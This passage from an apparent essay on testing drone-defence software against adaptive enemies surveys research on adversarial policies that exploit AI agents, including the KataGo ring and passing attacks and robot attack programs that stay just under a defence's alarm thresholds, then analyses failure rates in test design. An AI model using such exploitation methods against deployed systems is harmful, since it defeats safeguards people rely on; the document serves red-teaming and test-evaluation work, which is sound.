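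A further experiment showed that the opponent on the floor had been winning because the runner could see it. The researchers "masked" the runner by replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed, ordinary starting position. The masked runner did worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but it won 99% of the time against the opponent on the floor. An extra sensor can therefore make a system better in ordinary conditions and also give an enemy another way to manipulate it.

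Gleave and colleagues then tried to fix this weakness by training the runner further against the opponent that had beaten it. The opponent's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. But a runner trained only against that opponent lost its ability to deal with normal blockers. Mixing both kinds of opponent in training worked better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of the time, up from 48%.

When the researchers trained new opponents against the repaired runners, the new opponents won at least as often as the first one had, but they did it by lying where the runner would trip over them. That is arguably some progress, since the repair had removed the strangest failure and left one that involved physical contact. A tester who had replayed only the old opponent would have reported a fix and missed the new weakness.

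### The Go program that lost to a bad player

The simulated robots weren't especially capable, so a much stronger system might have fewer weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

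KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, and it can also search ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The attackers had the middle grade of access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. During a game they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Wang and colleagues' training method, victim-play, differed from KataGo's own in two main ways. First, KataGo had learned by playing itself, while the attacker played a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Second, when the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the finished program, so it started against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones whenever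 it was winning often enough.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well and won on points under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained with. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

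The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired version of KataGo, and it exposed a much deeper problem. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Won by the ring attacker |
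|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing repair | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| With the passing repair | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits already make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. More search clearly helped, but not enough to make the program safe at any practical speed. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the true figure for the bottom row could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties. The attack took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, more than the passing trick took.

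The ring attacker beats KataGo but is otherwise terrible at Go. It loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. These results are the best evidence that the attacker found a specific weakness in KataGo and didn't simply become a better player. They also show the problem with choosing test opponents by general skill, since a tester who ranked opponents by their records against ordinary players would have rejected this one.

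People could use the attack too. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to win. Other players used ring attacks against several other strong programs. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. But an enemy who can buy or capture a related system might find a weakness in it and rely on a human pilot to adapt the attack.

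Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Years of heavy use by skilled people had apparently not exposed weaknesses that an opponent trained to win could find.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker won steadily less often, and eventually won none of 50 games against one version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings. This extra training used more computing for each point of win rate than the original attack had, so Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more defensive training could eventually make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing.

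### Three repairs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether a more serious effort to defend Go programs would work. Go should be an easy case. The programs play far better than people, the opponent has few legal moves on each turn, and the developers already knew which attack to defend against. Go is also a contest by design, so playing well should not fundamentally conflict with being hard to exploit.

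They tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions, which was by then much more extensive. The second was a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained an attacker against the updated KataGo. The third was a new program trained with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudged large rings, and a vision transformer does not have that local bias.

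Before the researchers trained new attackers, each defence held up fairly well against old attacks. KataGo's later versions never lost to the original ring attacker. In the arms race, each version quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it had just trained on. The transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original attacker at 512 visits.

| Defence | New attacker | Visits per move | Won by the attacker |
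|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
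| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board then stopped it from taking a stone back. The researchers found it by starting from an early, half-trained attacker instead of the more fully trained one, which made it easier to discover a different kind of attack. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo against one shape of ring didn't reliably protect it against others.

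The arms race gave the program some protection. The separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% as much computing as the defended program, won easily when the program searched with 512 visits. At 4,096 visits the attacker almost always lost, and more training didn't help. But the final attacker in the series, using about 26% of the defended program's total computing, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Whether the arms race worked depends on how much search the program can do and how much computing an enemy is willing to use.

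The arms race also showed that a low attack score does not necessarily mean a system is safe. The fifth, sixth and eighth versions of the defended program looked relatively strong because the attackers trained against them did badly, but the final attacker later beat every version. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those three versions had been no more robust than the last one, and that their attackers had got stuck on poor strategies.

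Across the nine rounds, searching for attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. A developer who budgets mainly for repairs is therefore likely to run out of money for finding the next weakness. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that needs less computing. It searches for game situations where a trained player does badly, without training an opponent. It is fast and doesn't depend on how the player works inside, but developers would still need an opponent to find out whether an enemy could bring those situations about.

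Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility of a solution. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually cover the important ones. They also suggest training against a whole population of players, since a system that plays only against itself may leave large parts of the game unexplored. Finally, they suggest letting the defender update while an attacker is learning. That could help in the field, but it would make testing harder, because there would no longer be one frozen version to test.

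The same problem has a longer history in image recognition. An attacker can often make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, give the wrong label by changing the pixels slightly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed attacks for thirteen published defences and weakened all of them. Most of the defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks, but they had often reused one that beat an earlier defence. No single attack worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that testers have to tailor an attack to each defence. *Position* (2025) likewise describes classifier defences as designed against specific attacks and usually weak against others. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), training on attacked images has held up in practice, but it scales poorly to large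 models and somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

### More attackers, and attackers that write code

Two more recent studies go beyond contests between one attacker and one defender. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks at contests with several parties, including maps from the strategy game StarCraft II, where the attacker works through nominally neutral agents. The researchers retrained the system under test against three such agents on one map, but the training never stabilised and the system got worse at its normal task. A defence called PATROL worked for one attacker against one defender, provided the defender knew about the attack in advance. It failed when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them. This is a reason for an airfield to be careful with a fix that developers have tested against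 a single drone.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) uses software agents to write and revise attack and defence programs for simulated robots. The attack programs interfere with the robot's internal messages, for example by faking sensor readings or sending commands to its motors. A humanoid robot reached its goal in all 16 runs without an attack. Attacks stopped the undefended robot in 30 of 40 runs. In the 90 runs that paired these successful attacks with defences, the robot reached its goal only 11 times.

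The attackers often succeeded by staying just inside the defender's limits. The defence program checked whether reported positions were plausible and capped how fast they could change. One later attack faked the robot's progress towards its goal slowly enough to stay under the cap. Another distorted the robot's rotation readings by less than the alarm threshold. As in the slow drone example, an observant opponent can learn a fixed threshold and stay just below it.

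The other 30 joint runs used attacks that hadn't stopped the undefended robot, yet the defended robot reached the goal in only 14 of them. The defence may have reacted badly to harmless interference, or the attacks may have been aimed at the defence itself, which would explain why they didn't stop a robot without one. Either way, testers should run new attacks against the system with and without its latest repair, because a repair can introduce a new weakness.

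### Drones and aircraft

In research on simulated aircraft, an "adversary" is often not an enemy at all. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains a flight controller against a second program that tries to destabilise the aircraft. The second program stands in for disturbances and errors in the aircraft model. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) mixes a learned opponent's action directly into the drone's own. If the opponent's share is $\alpha$, the drone carries out

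$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{agent}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{adv}}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the opponent supplies a fifth of every command. Training this way may well produce a steadier drone. But few enemies can directly alter a drone's commands, and sending a decoy from the north is a very different tactic.

*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) trains teams of simulated fighters against a changing pool of opponents. The pool starts with a rule-based expert, and training adds learned strategies over time. This should keep the fighters from specialising too narrowly in beating one enemy. But every opponent in the pool was created before the fighters finished training, so none has trained against the final version.

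In one experiment with *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, the researchers froze their trained pilots and tested them against the same fixed, rule-based opponent throughout, rather than an adaptive one. Each pilot flew five types of aircraft, with 960 duels per type. This is a sensible way to find out whether a strategy learned in an F-16 still works in an F-15. More duels would give a more precise win rate against that opponent, but wouldn't show how the pilots would perform against an opponent that had studied them.

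*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study to a test of a drone swarm. It simulated teams of slower predators chasing faster prey on a flat map. The predators were the frozen system under test, and the attacker controlled the prey. Attackers in earlier studies usually saw the whole contest, which real attackers seldom do. *SUB-PLAY* limited the attacker's view in different ways, so that the prey lost sight of predators at random, couldn't see past a certain distance, or couldn't see into a forest.

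Their method splits the problem by how many predators the prey can see. With three predators, it trains four strategies, for seeing none, one, two or all three, and the prey switches between them during the chase. Some of these cases are too rare to provide enough practice on their own, so the method shares experience between neighbouring cases.

The figures below are for two prey and three predators, with each predator invisible half the time.

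| How the prey chose its moves | Chases ending in a catch |
|---|---|
| Simple hand-written rule | 92% |
| Trained by self-play | 92% |
| Trained against the frozen predators | 73% |
| SUB-PLAY | 58% |

Most of the improvement came from practising against the actual predators, but handling the missing information also added a good deal. The attack needed little training time, as the prey took about 2.4% as long to train as the predators.

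The prey did almost as well without seeing the predators. They were caught in 64% of chases, compared with 63% when they could see everything, though they collided more often. Ma and colleagues noticed that the prey tended to race to the edge of the map and stay there, which doesn't require much watching. During a chase, these blind prey were close to following a script, but one shaped by many earlier chases. In the airfield example, they correspond to the planner who adapts only between raids. A test that includes only opponents who react during the raid would miss that kind of enemy.

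The prey's strategy was narrow, like the strategies used against KataGo. Predators that followed hand-written rules caught the SUB-PLAY prey slightly more often than they caught prey that followed a simple rule. Retraining the predators for five rounds didn't stop the attack.

Rotating between several sets of predators made practically no difference when the attacker had practised against all of them. When it had practised against only a third, the attack became less effective in 26 of 30 settings, by as much as 43%, and slightly more effective in the other four. So variety can help, but mainly while it stays secret. An air force that fields one software version at every base and leaves it unchanged for a year loses most of that benefit.

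Ma and colleagues tested in only two flat, simple worlds, and their attacker needed many practice chases. The results are decent evidence that an opponent can find a weakness without a full view, but they are little help in judging how easily a real drone team would find one.

### What the games leave out of war

Someone planning to attack an airfield has more options than a Go player, who can only place a stone or pass. The attacker can jam the radar, copy the flight pattern of a friendly drone, cut the power, or decide not to come. A trained opponent, like a worst-case search, can't use options the simulator leaves out, so in this respect the experiments probably make the defender's job look easier than it is.

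In other respects, these experiments make defence look too hard. KataGo's attackers had a copy of its network and could lose any number of games, paying only for electricity. A real attacker may get only a handful of tries at a base whose software it has never seen, and each try can use up drones and money and give away surprise. A tester can represent this by limiting the attacker's practice or withholding the copy. Someone then has to justify the chosen limit, because the result may depend heavily on it.

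The games also have a clear winner, and Gleave and colleagues deliberately chose such games. In war, the two sides may not be fighting over the same thing. An enemy might accept losing every drone if the base uses up its interceptors before a second raid. A trained opponent will try this only if its score rewards it.

None of the robots or Go programs had a human supervisor. A person watching KataGo could have seen the ring forming, since even weak players know how to avoid this mistake. The supervisor at the airfield might also notice that every interceptor is chasing the same decoy and call a halt. But the supervisor may have only seconds to think, compared with minutes for a Go player, so the opponent needs to practise against the software and the person together. People are too slow and expensive to include in millions of training runs. A workable compromise is to train the opponent against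 the software alone, then test it against the full crew in a smaller number of live or virtual runs.

Live runs also catch attacks that work only in simulation. The robots in You Shall Not Pass received exact readings of each other's joints, with no glare, dust or dropped frames, and a strategy that depends on such precision may fail outdoors. An opponent can also learn to exploit a mistake in the simulator, such as a radar model that loses anything flying below ten metres. Before the developers redesign the base-defence software around a trained attack, someone should fly that attack at the real radar.

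## Why does treating enemy tactics as a test factor understate risk?

Few test programmes can afford a trained attacker or a red team for every run. It is cheaper to list a few enemy tactics and treat them as levels of a factor, alongside factors such as visibility and wind. US testers have planned this way for years. A briefing by the Air Force's operational test centre, AFOTEC (2009), uses two factors, the aircraft's altitude and the type of threat, to describe the "battlespace conditions" in an example about bombing a target.

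*Design of Experiments*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, gives a fuller example in its plan for testing a guided weapon against moving ships. The plan merges the ship's manoeuvring, radio-frequency countermeasures and GPS jamming into one yes/no factor called "location defenses". A second merges infrared countermeasures, camouflage and the presence of other shipping. With 80 runs, the testers have a 99% chance of detecting a large effect (two standard deviations) from either factor. In several test phases, they compare the overall average miss distance with the required value and also analyse the factors separately.

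The statistics are sound, but they model a ship's defences like the weather, which doesn't change in response to a weapon's weaknesses. An enemy who learns that decoys work will use more of them. Testers who overlook this can make five separate errors, and a small invented example shows the size of each.

### Four failure rates from one table

Suppose the base-defence system has the failure rates below. A raid counts as a failure if at least one hostile drone gets through. Clear air and haze are equally likely.

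| Tactic | Clear air | Haze | Average for the tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct approach | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Low approach | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Decoys | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.275 |

Write $f(a,w)$ for the chance that the system fails against tactic $a$ in weather $w$, and $p(w)$ for how often that weather occurs. With $m$ tactics on the list, the average failure rate is

$$\bar F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_a \sum_w p(w)\, f(a,w),$$

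which comes to 0.217. An attacker who has to use the same tactic in all weathers would choose the low approach, the worst fixed tactic for the defence:

$$F_{\text{fixed}} = \max_a \sum_w p(w)\, f(a,w) = 0.30.$$

An attacker who checks the weather first can send decoys in clear air and fly low in haze:

$$F_{\text{sees}} = \sum_w p(w)\, \max_a f(a,w) = \tfrac12(0.45) + \tfrac12(0.50) = 0.475.$$

If the attacker can also choose the day, it waits for haze:

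$$F_{\text{waits}} = \max_{a,w} f(a,w) = 0.50.$$

These four numbers come in the same order for any table, although some of them may be equal:

$$\bar F \le F_{\text{fixed}} \le F_{\text{sees}} \le F_{\text{waits}}.$$

Each step gives the attacker a choice that it didn't have before, and it can always ignore a choice that doesn't help.

All three attackers are playing a best response, but from different sets of strategies. Let $\sigma$ be a strategy, $F(\sigma)$ the failure rate it causes, and $\Sigma$ the set of strategies open to the opponent. Then the best response and the exploitability of the system are

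$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_{\sigma \in \Sigma} F(\sigma), \qquad E = F(\sigma^*) - F_{\text{ref}},$$

where $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the failure rate against the stated reference level of play. An attacker who can't see the weather has three strategies, one for each tactic. An attacker who can see it has nine, because it can pair any of three tactics for clear air with any of three for haze. Against the attacker who sees the weather, the system's exploitability is 0.258 if the reference is the average over the list, and 0.175 if the reference is the worst fixed tactic. A test report that gives an exploitability figure without stating $\Sigma$ and the reference therefore tells the reader very little.

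Suppose the airfield's requirement allows the system to fail in at most 25% of raids. The average failure rate of 0.217 meets this requirement, but the rate against each of the three attackers would exceed 25%.

### Averaging over tactics

The average of 0.217 is the correct failure rate against an enemy who picks tactics at random, with equal probability. Averaging over the weather is easier to defend, because the weather varies independently of the base, and an attacker who has to strike on a particular day cannot choose the conditions.

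The average also depends on how the planner divides the list of tactics. Suppose the planner splits the direct approach into four tactics (from the north, south, east and west), each with the same failure rates as before. The list now has six tactics, and the average over its twelve cells falls to 0.146. Neither the system nor the enemy has changed, and the failure rate under the worst fixed tactic is still 0.30. A planner could do this without meaning to flatter the system, because direct approaches are easy to describe and cheap to fly.

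Weighting the tactics unequally would not solve the problem, even if someone could justify particular weights for an enemy's choices, which is disputed. If the weights are the same in both weathers, the result is a weighted average of 0.075, 0.30 and 0.275, so it cannot exceed 0.30. Reproducing the 0.475 would require weights that change with the weather, and such weights describe a strategy rather than just a mix of tactics.

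### Leaving out interactions

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Haze makes the low approach much more dangerous and decoys much less so, which is a strong interaction. A statistical model with main effects only leaves this out. It starts from the overall average, then adds one adjustment for the tactic and one for the weather. For the low approach in haze it predicts

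$$0.217 + 0.083 + 0.017 = 0.317,$$

when the true rate is 0.50.

The model also makes it look as if the attacker gains nothing by checking the weather. With $\mu$ for the overall average, $\alpha_a$ for the tactic's adjustment and $\beta_w$ for the weather's, the worst tactic in weather $w$ gives

$$\max_a\,(\mu + \alpha_a + \beta_w) = \mu + \beta_w + \max_a \alpha_a,$$

so the same tactic comes out worst in every weather. Here the model picks the low approach in both, and its estimate for the attacker who sees the weather is 0.30, the same as for one who doesn't. Testers who fit only main effects have in effect assumed, before the first drone takes off, that this kind of observation is worthless.

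An early test can do more damage by removing a factor from later tests. DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), a memo to the armed services' test agencies, recommends screening out unimportant factors before operational testing, and accepts that a simpler model may be enough for screening. The guided-weapon plan likewise allows testers to drop factors that earlier tests find insignificant and redesign the operational test around the rest. At the airfield, such screening could easily remove weather. Averaged over tactics, the system fails in 20% of raids in clear air and about 23% in haze. Testers would need around 2,000 raids in each weather to detect that difference reliably (an 80% chance of detection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm), but only about 20 in each to detect the effect of weather on the low approach alone.

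For the operational test itself, the DOT&E memo generally recommends a second-order model, which includes every interaction between two factors. It justifies this by the "sparsity of effects", the principle that a few main effects and low-order interactions dominate most systems. A second-order model would reveal the problem at the airfield, because that problem involves only two factors.

A second-order model predicts a failure less accurately as the number of conditions that must coincide to cause it grows. For example, a system with yes/no conditions might fail whenever one particular group of them coincides, and never otherwise. If testers cover every combination equally and the group has three members, the model predicts a failure rate of 0.875 for the combination that always fails, which is high enough to alert testers. With five members, it predicts 0.50, and the average failure rate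 across all combinations is only about 3%. NIST's finding that failures can involve as many as six factors suggests that such cases exist but are uncommon. They matter more when an enemy can control the conditions involved, or recognise when they coincide, because it can then cause the failure repeatedly.

The second half of the guided-weapon plan, which covers fixed targets on land, shows that being able to detect interactions doesn't help testers assess enemy tactics if the main design leaves those tactics out. That design has 32 combinations, each repeated three times, and gives testers a better than 85% chance of detecting a shift of one standard deviation from any two-way interaction. But its factors are terrain, the target's orientation, its contrast and the sun's elevation, so it includes no enemy action. GPS jamming, infrared countermeasures and camouflage appear only in 30 separate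 demonstration runs.

All twelve GPS-jamming runs take place in mountains. The sun is low in the six runs with the jammer at the weapon's own altitude and high in the six with the other jamming pattern, so testers can't separate the effect of the jamming pattern from that of the sun. This may be harmless, but the weapon uses an infrared seeker near the target, and if it relies on that seeker more heavily without GPS, the sun's position would be important. The planners meant these runs to demonstrate performance under jamming and compare it with the older weapon's, not to estimate interactions.

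### Ignoring what the opponent sees

An attacker can check the weather before a raid, but much of what would help it, such as which way the interceptors have gone, becomes visible only during the raid. A simple guarding problem shows how much the attacker can gain from this information.

An intruder has to walk past ten points on a path. At each one, a camera looks left or right at random, and the intruder passes on the left or the right. The intruder stays unseen at that point if the camera is looking the other way. Someone who commits to a route in advance has an even chance at each point, so the chance of passing all ten is

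$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}.$$

An intruder who can see the camera before each step just takes the other side, and always gets through.

All 1,024 possible routes are equally bad. Testers could make the route a factor instead of averaging over routes, walk each one thousands of times, and estimate every interaction between the ten steps. They would correctly report that no route works more than about 0.1% of the time, but they would still miss an intruder who never fails.

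In symbols, let $w_t$ be the direction of the camera at point $t$, $a_t$ the side the intruder takes, and $L$ equal 1 if the intruder passes all ten points unseen and 0 otherwise. The best fixed route and the best reactive strategy are worth

$$V_{\text{route}} = \max_{a_1,\dots,a_{10}} \mathbb{E}[L], \qquad V_{\text{react}} = \mathbb{E}_{w_1}\max_{a_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{w_2}\max_{a_2}\cdots\mathbb{E}_{w_{10}}\max_{a_{10}} L,$$

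where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the camera's random movements. The two expressions differ only in the order of events. On a fixed route, the intruder makes all ten choices before the camera moves. A reactive intruder makes each choice after seeing where the camera points. The difference, $V_{\text{react}} - V_{\text{route}}$, is the value of observing during the run, and here it is almost 1.

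Partial observation also helps a great deal. An intruder who can see the camera at $k$ of the ten points gets through with probability $2^{-(10-k)}$, so seeing it at seven points raises the chance to one in eight. But if the camera turns again between the intruder's glance and the next step, the glance is useless and the chance goes back to 1 in 1,024. A test therefore has to roughly reproduce the delays a real opponent would face, because an opponent who sees too quickly would make the system look worse than it is.

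A search for the most likely failure would undervalue this weakness. Adaptive stress testing on a fixed route would treat each camera movement as a disturbance with probability 0.5. The sequence that lets the intruder through has probability 1/1,024 and a log score of about −6.9, so the search would rank it below an equally serious failure caused by a single gust of probability 0.01, which scores about −4.6. That ranking is right for accidents, since the camera will almost always see somebody who wanders down the path by mistake, but it is wrong for an intruder who is watching the camera and so doesn't depend on chance.

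The airfield attacker has the same advantage when it sends a decoy first and watches where the interceptors go. If random differences in radar detection decide which of two groups the interceptors chase, an attacker who must choose beforehand which group to arm will choose wrongly about half the time.

### Closing the list of tactics

So far the airfield's attacker has had only three tactics to choose from. In US practice, planners start with intelligence when listing the threats for a test. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), a manual for writing test plans, tells them to describe and justify the threats they will test against and to cite the system's current threat report or equivalent intelligence. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* guidance likewise asks planners to explain how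 they will use the threat assessment to define a realistic test environment.

Basing test factors on known threats is a sensible start because it ties the test to weapons that enemies actually have, but it works better for equipment than for tactics. Analysts can count an enemy's jammers and measure their power. However, a tactic that exploits a predictable behavior of the software under test may not exist until the enemy has seen that software operate.

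If the slow drone that the base-defence software mistakes for a bird gets through 90% of the time in either weather, the enemy's best response has a success rate of 0.90. If nobody listed that drone as a tactic, testers could fly a million raids in the six listed cells and still find nothing worse than 0.50, though they would have estimated that 0.50 extremely precisely. The DOT&E memo warns more generally that design of experiments has no "magical" way to predict performance in untested regions.

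Adding a tactic to the list cannot lower the failure rate against an opponent's best response, because the opponent can ignore the new option. It can lower the average failure rate, as dividing up the direct approach did. A planner who adds several weak tactics for completeness will therefore make the system look safer without changing what a capable enemy can do.

### Expecting tactics to stay put after a repair

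Suppose the developers now work on the worst cell, the low approach in haze, and cut its failure rate from 0.50 to 0.05 without changing the other five.

| Measure | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the table | 0.217 | 0.142 |
| Worst fixed tactic | 0.30 (low approach) | 0.275 (decoys) |
| Opponent who sees the weather | 0.475 | 0.275 |
| Opponent who waits | 0.50 (low approach in haze) | 0.45 (decoys in clear air) |

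If testers replay the attack that used to work, the failure rate will be a tenth of what it was. But an enemy who can choose the day will now wait for clear air instead of haze, and will get through 45% of the time. The average failure rate is now well below the required limit of 25%, but all three attackers can still push the rate above it.

The repair was worth making, but its benefit depends so heavily on the attacker that a single figure for the improvement would be misleading. Against an attacker who sees the weather but can't wait for it, the failure rate fell by about 42%, more than the 35% fall in the average failure rate. Checking the weather no longer gives that attacker any advantage, because decoys now work at least as well as any other tactic in both weathers. Against the attacker who waits, the failure rate fell by only 10%.

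A second repair, to decoys in clear air, would help far more. If it also brought that cell down to 0.05, no cell would be above 0.10, so an attacker restricted to the table could not exceed 0.10. Developers who keep repairing the worst cell in a short, closed list will soon run out of bad cells. Whether this works in practice depends on how many tactics the list omits, and in the Go experiments new attacks kept turning up after each repair.

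The search for a new best response should continue after the system enters service, because the enemy can keep changing tactics. In a related recommendation, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called for replacing an approach built around the purchase of each system with continuous testing and assessment of adversary capabilities. Its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) also observed that much of what people learn about a system's performance comes after formal testing ends.

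### Limits of the argument

However, a complete worst-case search over a list of cells finds an attack success rate at least as high as any opponent confined to those cells can achieve. The opponent's success rate under any strategy is a weighted average of the rates in the cells it ends up in, and a weighted average can't exceed the largest value. At the airfield, such a search would report 0.50, slightly above the 0.475 that the attacker who sees the weather can achieve.

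This applies to the camera too, if testers define the cells broadly enough. Combining 1,024 routes with 1,024 sequences of camera movements gives about a million cells, and the intruder gets through in 1,024 of them. A search for the worst cell, regardless of likelihood, would find one of these and give a failure rate of 1, the same as for the reactive intruder. Testers understate the risk when they weight the cells by how often they would occur by chance, or when they vary only the route.

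Reacting also doesn't help an opponent when nothing in the run is random. If the camera always turns in the same pattern, an intruder who knows the pattern can pass without watching it. In a deterministic run, a reactive strategy produces one sequence of moves from a given start, and a script of those moves will do just as well. A reactive strategy like the one Qin and colleagues trained is more useful than a script only when the starting position changes or noise makes each run different.

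The rate for the opponent who waits can also mislead, because it is per raid, not per day. If haze comes on half of all days, an attacker who waits for it gets through on 25% of days. One who attacks every day with the best tactic for the weather gets through on 47.5%. Waiting makes sense for an enemy with few drones, but not for one with plenty of drones and only a week to close the runway.

Finally, the worst result in a table is partly bad luck. Suppose all six cells had the same true failure rate of 0.20 and testers flew ten raids in each. The highest observed rate would average about 0.37. Reporting that figure would overstate the risk in this closed list, and developers might waste months repairing a weakness that wasn't there. As with the best of several trained attackers, the remedy is to measure the worst cell again on fresh runs.

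### The designers' reply

Designers of experiments can fairly say that their method doesn't require averaging over tactics. The DOT&E memo defines the goal of operational testing as characterising performance across the whole range of operating conditions. It criticises calculating the number of runs from the overall mean alone, because this ignores where in the range the runs fall. On this view, treating a tactic as a factor is harmless if testers estimate the interactions and report the results for each tactic separately instead of averaging them. Readers can easily calculate both the 0.475 and the 0.50 from the six-cell table.

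Designers also have a good objection to testing only the worst cases, which the memo calls a risky approach. Suppose testers flew only low approaches in haze and decoys in clear air. They would see the system fail in nearly half of both sets of raids, but they couldn't tell whether the low approach was dangerous in itself or only in haze, because they would never have seen it in clear air. Developers also need results from combinations where failures are less common to work out what to repair. Designers don't necessarily claim that their method covers everything. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems has separate sections for statistical test design, adversarial testing and automated boundary search.

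The reply is right about averaging and interactions, and it also covers cases where the enemy observes something already listed as a factor in the table, such as the weather. It doesn't resolve the camera example, because accurate results for each route would still miss an intruder who reacts. Careful reporting also can't supply a tactic missing from the test, or show what an enemy will do after a repair that nobody has tested.

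Testers also do not always do the analysis the method allows. DOT&E sent the memo because it had seen people in government and industry misusing calculations based on the overall mean. DOT&E's own guided-weapon example compares an overall average with the requirement before analysing the factors. If a programme manager sees only whether the system met the threshold, a careful table in an appendix may not change the decision.

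Designers could go further and make the type of opponent the factor instead of the tactic. The levels might be a scripted raid, a trained attacker, and a red team free to change its plans, with separate results for each. For the camera, the levels would be an intruder on a fixed route and one who can see where the camera is pointing. The results would be about 0.1% and 100%, and their average of about 50% would be wrong for both.

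## Can an enemy's choices be given probabilities?

Anyone who averages over enemy tactics gives each tactic a probability, even if the probabilities are all equal. Risk analysts who study terrorism have long disagreed about whether such probabilities mean anything. Their fullest debate was about a US attempt to rank the dangers of biological attack.

### Attackers as chance events

A 2004 presidential directive ordered regular assessments of the biological weapons threat, the first due by January 2006. The Department of Homeland Security considered three methods and chose one based mainly on probabilistic risk analysis, according to Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Engineers use this analysis for hazards such as reactor accidents. One of its main tools is the event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one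 way. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence.

An event tree for a reactor might branch on whether a valve sticks. The 2006 bioterrorism tree had 18 stages, some of which branched on what terrorists would decide to do. Experts assigned probabilities to those decisions, much as they would to a valve sticking.

At the department's request, the National Research Council reviewed the assessment in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008). The council objected that the probabilities given to terrorists' decisions did not depend on how much harm an attack would do. Real terrorists pick targets and methods likely to achieve what they want, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 had shown. The council's committee thought the resulting rankings were probably skewed by an amount nobody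 could assess. It told the department not to base decisions on them until it had fixed the problems, and to try modelling terrorists as "intelligent adversaries" who pursue their own objectives.

The committee also noted that TOPOFF 3, the most comprehensive US terrorism response exercise up to then, had rehearsed responses to scripted attacks. It recommended red teams as a fairly cheap way for decision makers to learn what they had overlooked. But red teams only reveal weaknesses, and the department also had to decide how to divide its money among defences.

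### In defence of probabilities

Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities. They started from a common formula for terrorism risk,

$$\text{Risk} = P(A) \times P(S \mid A) \times C,$$

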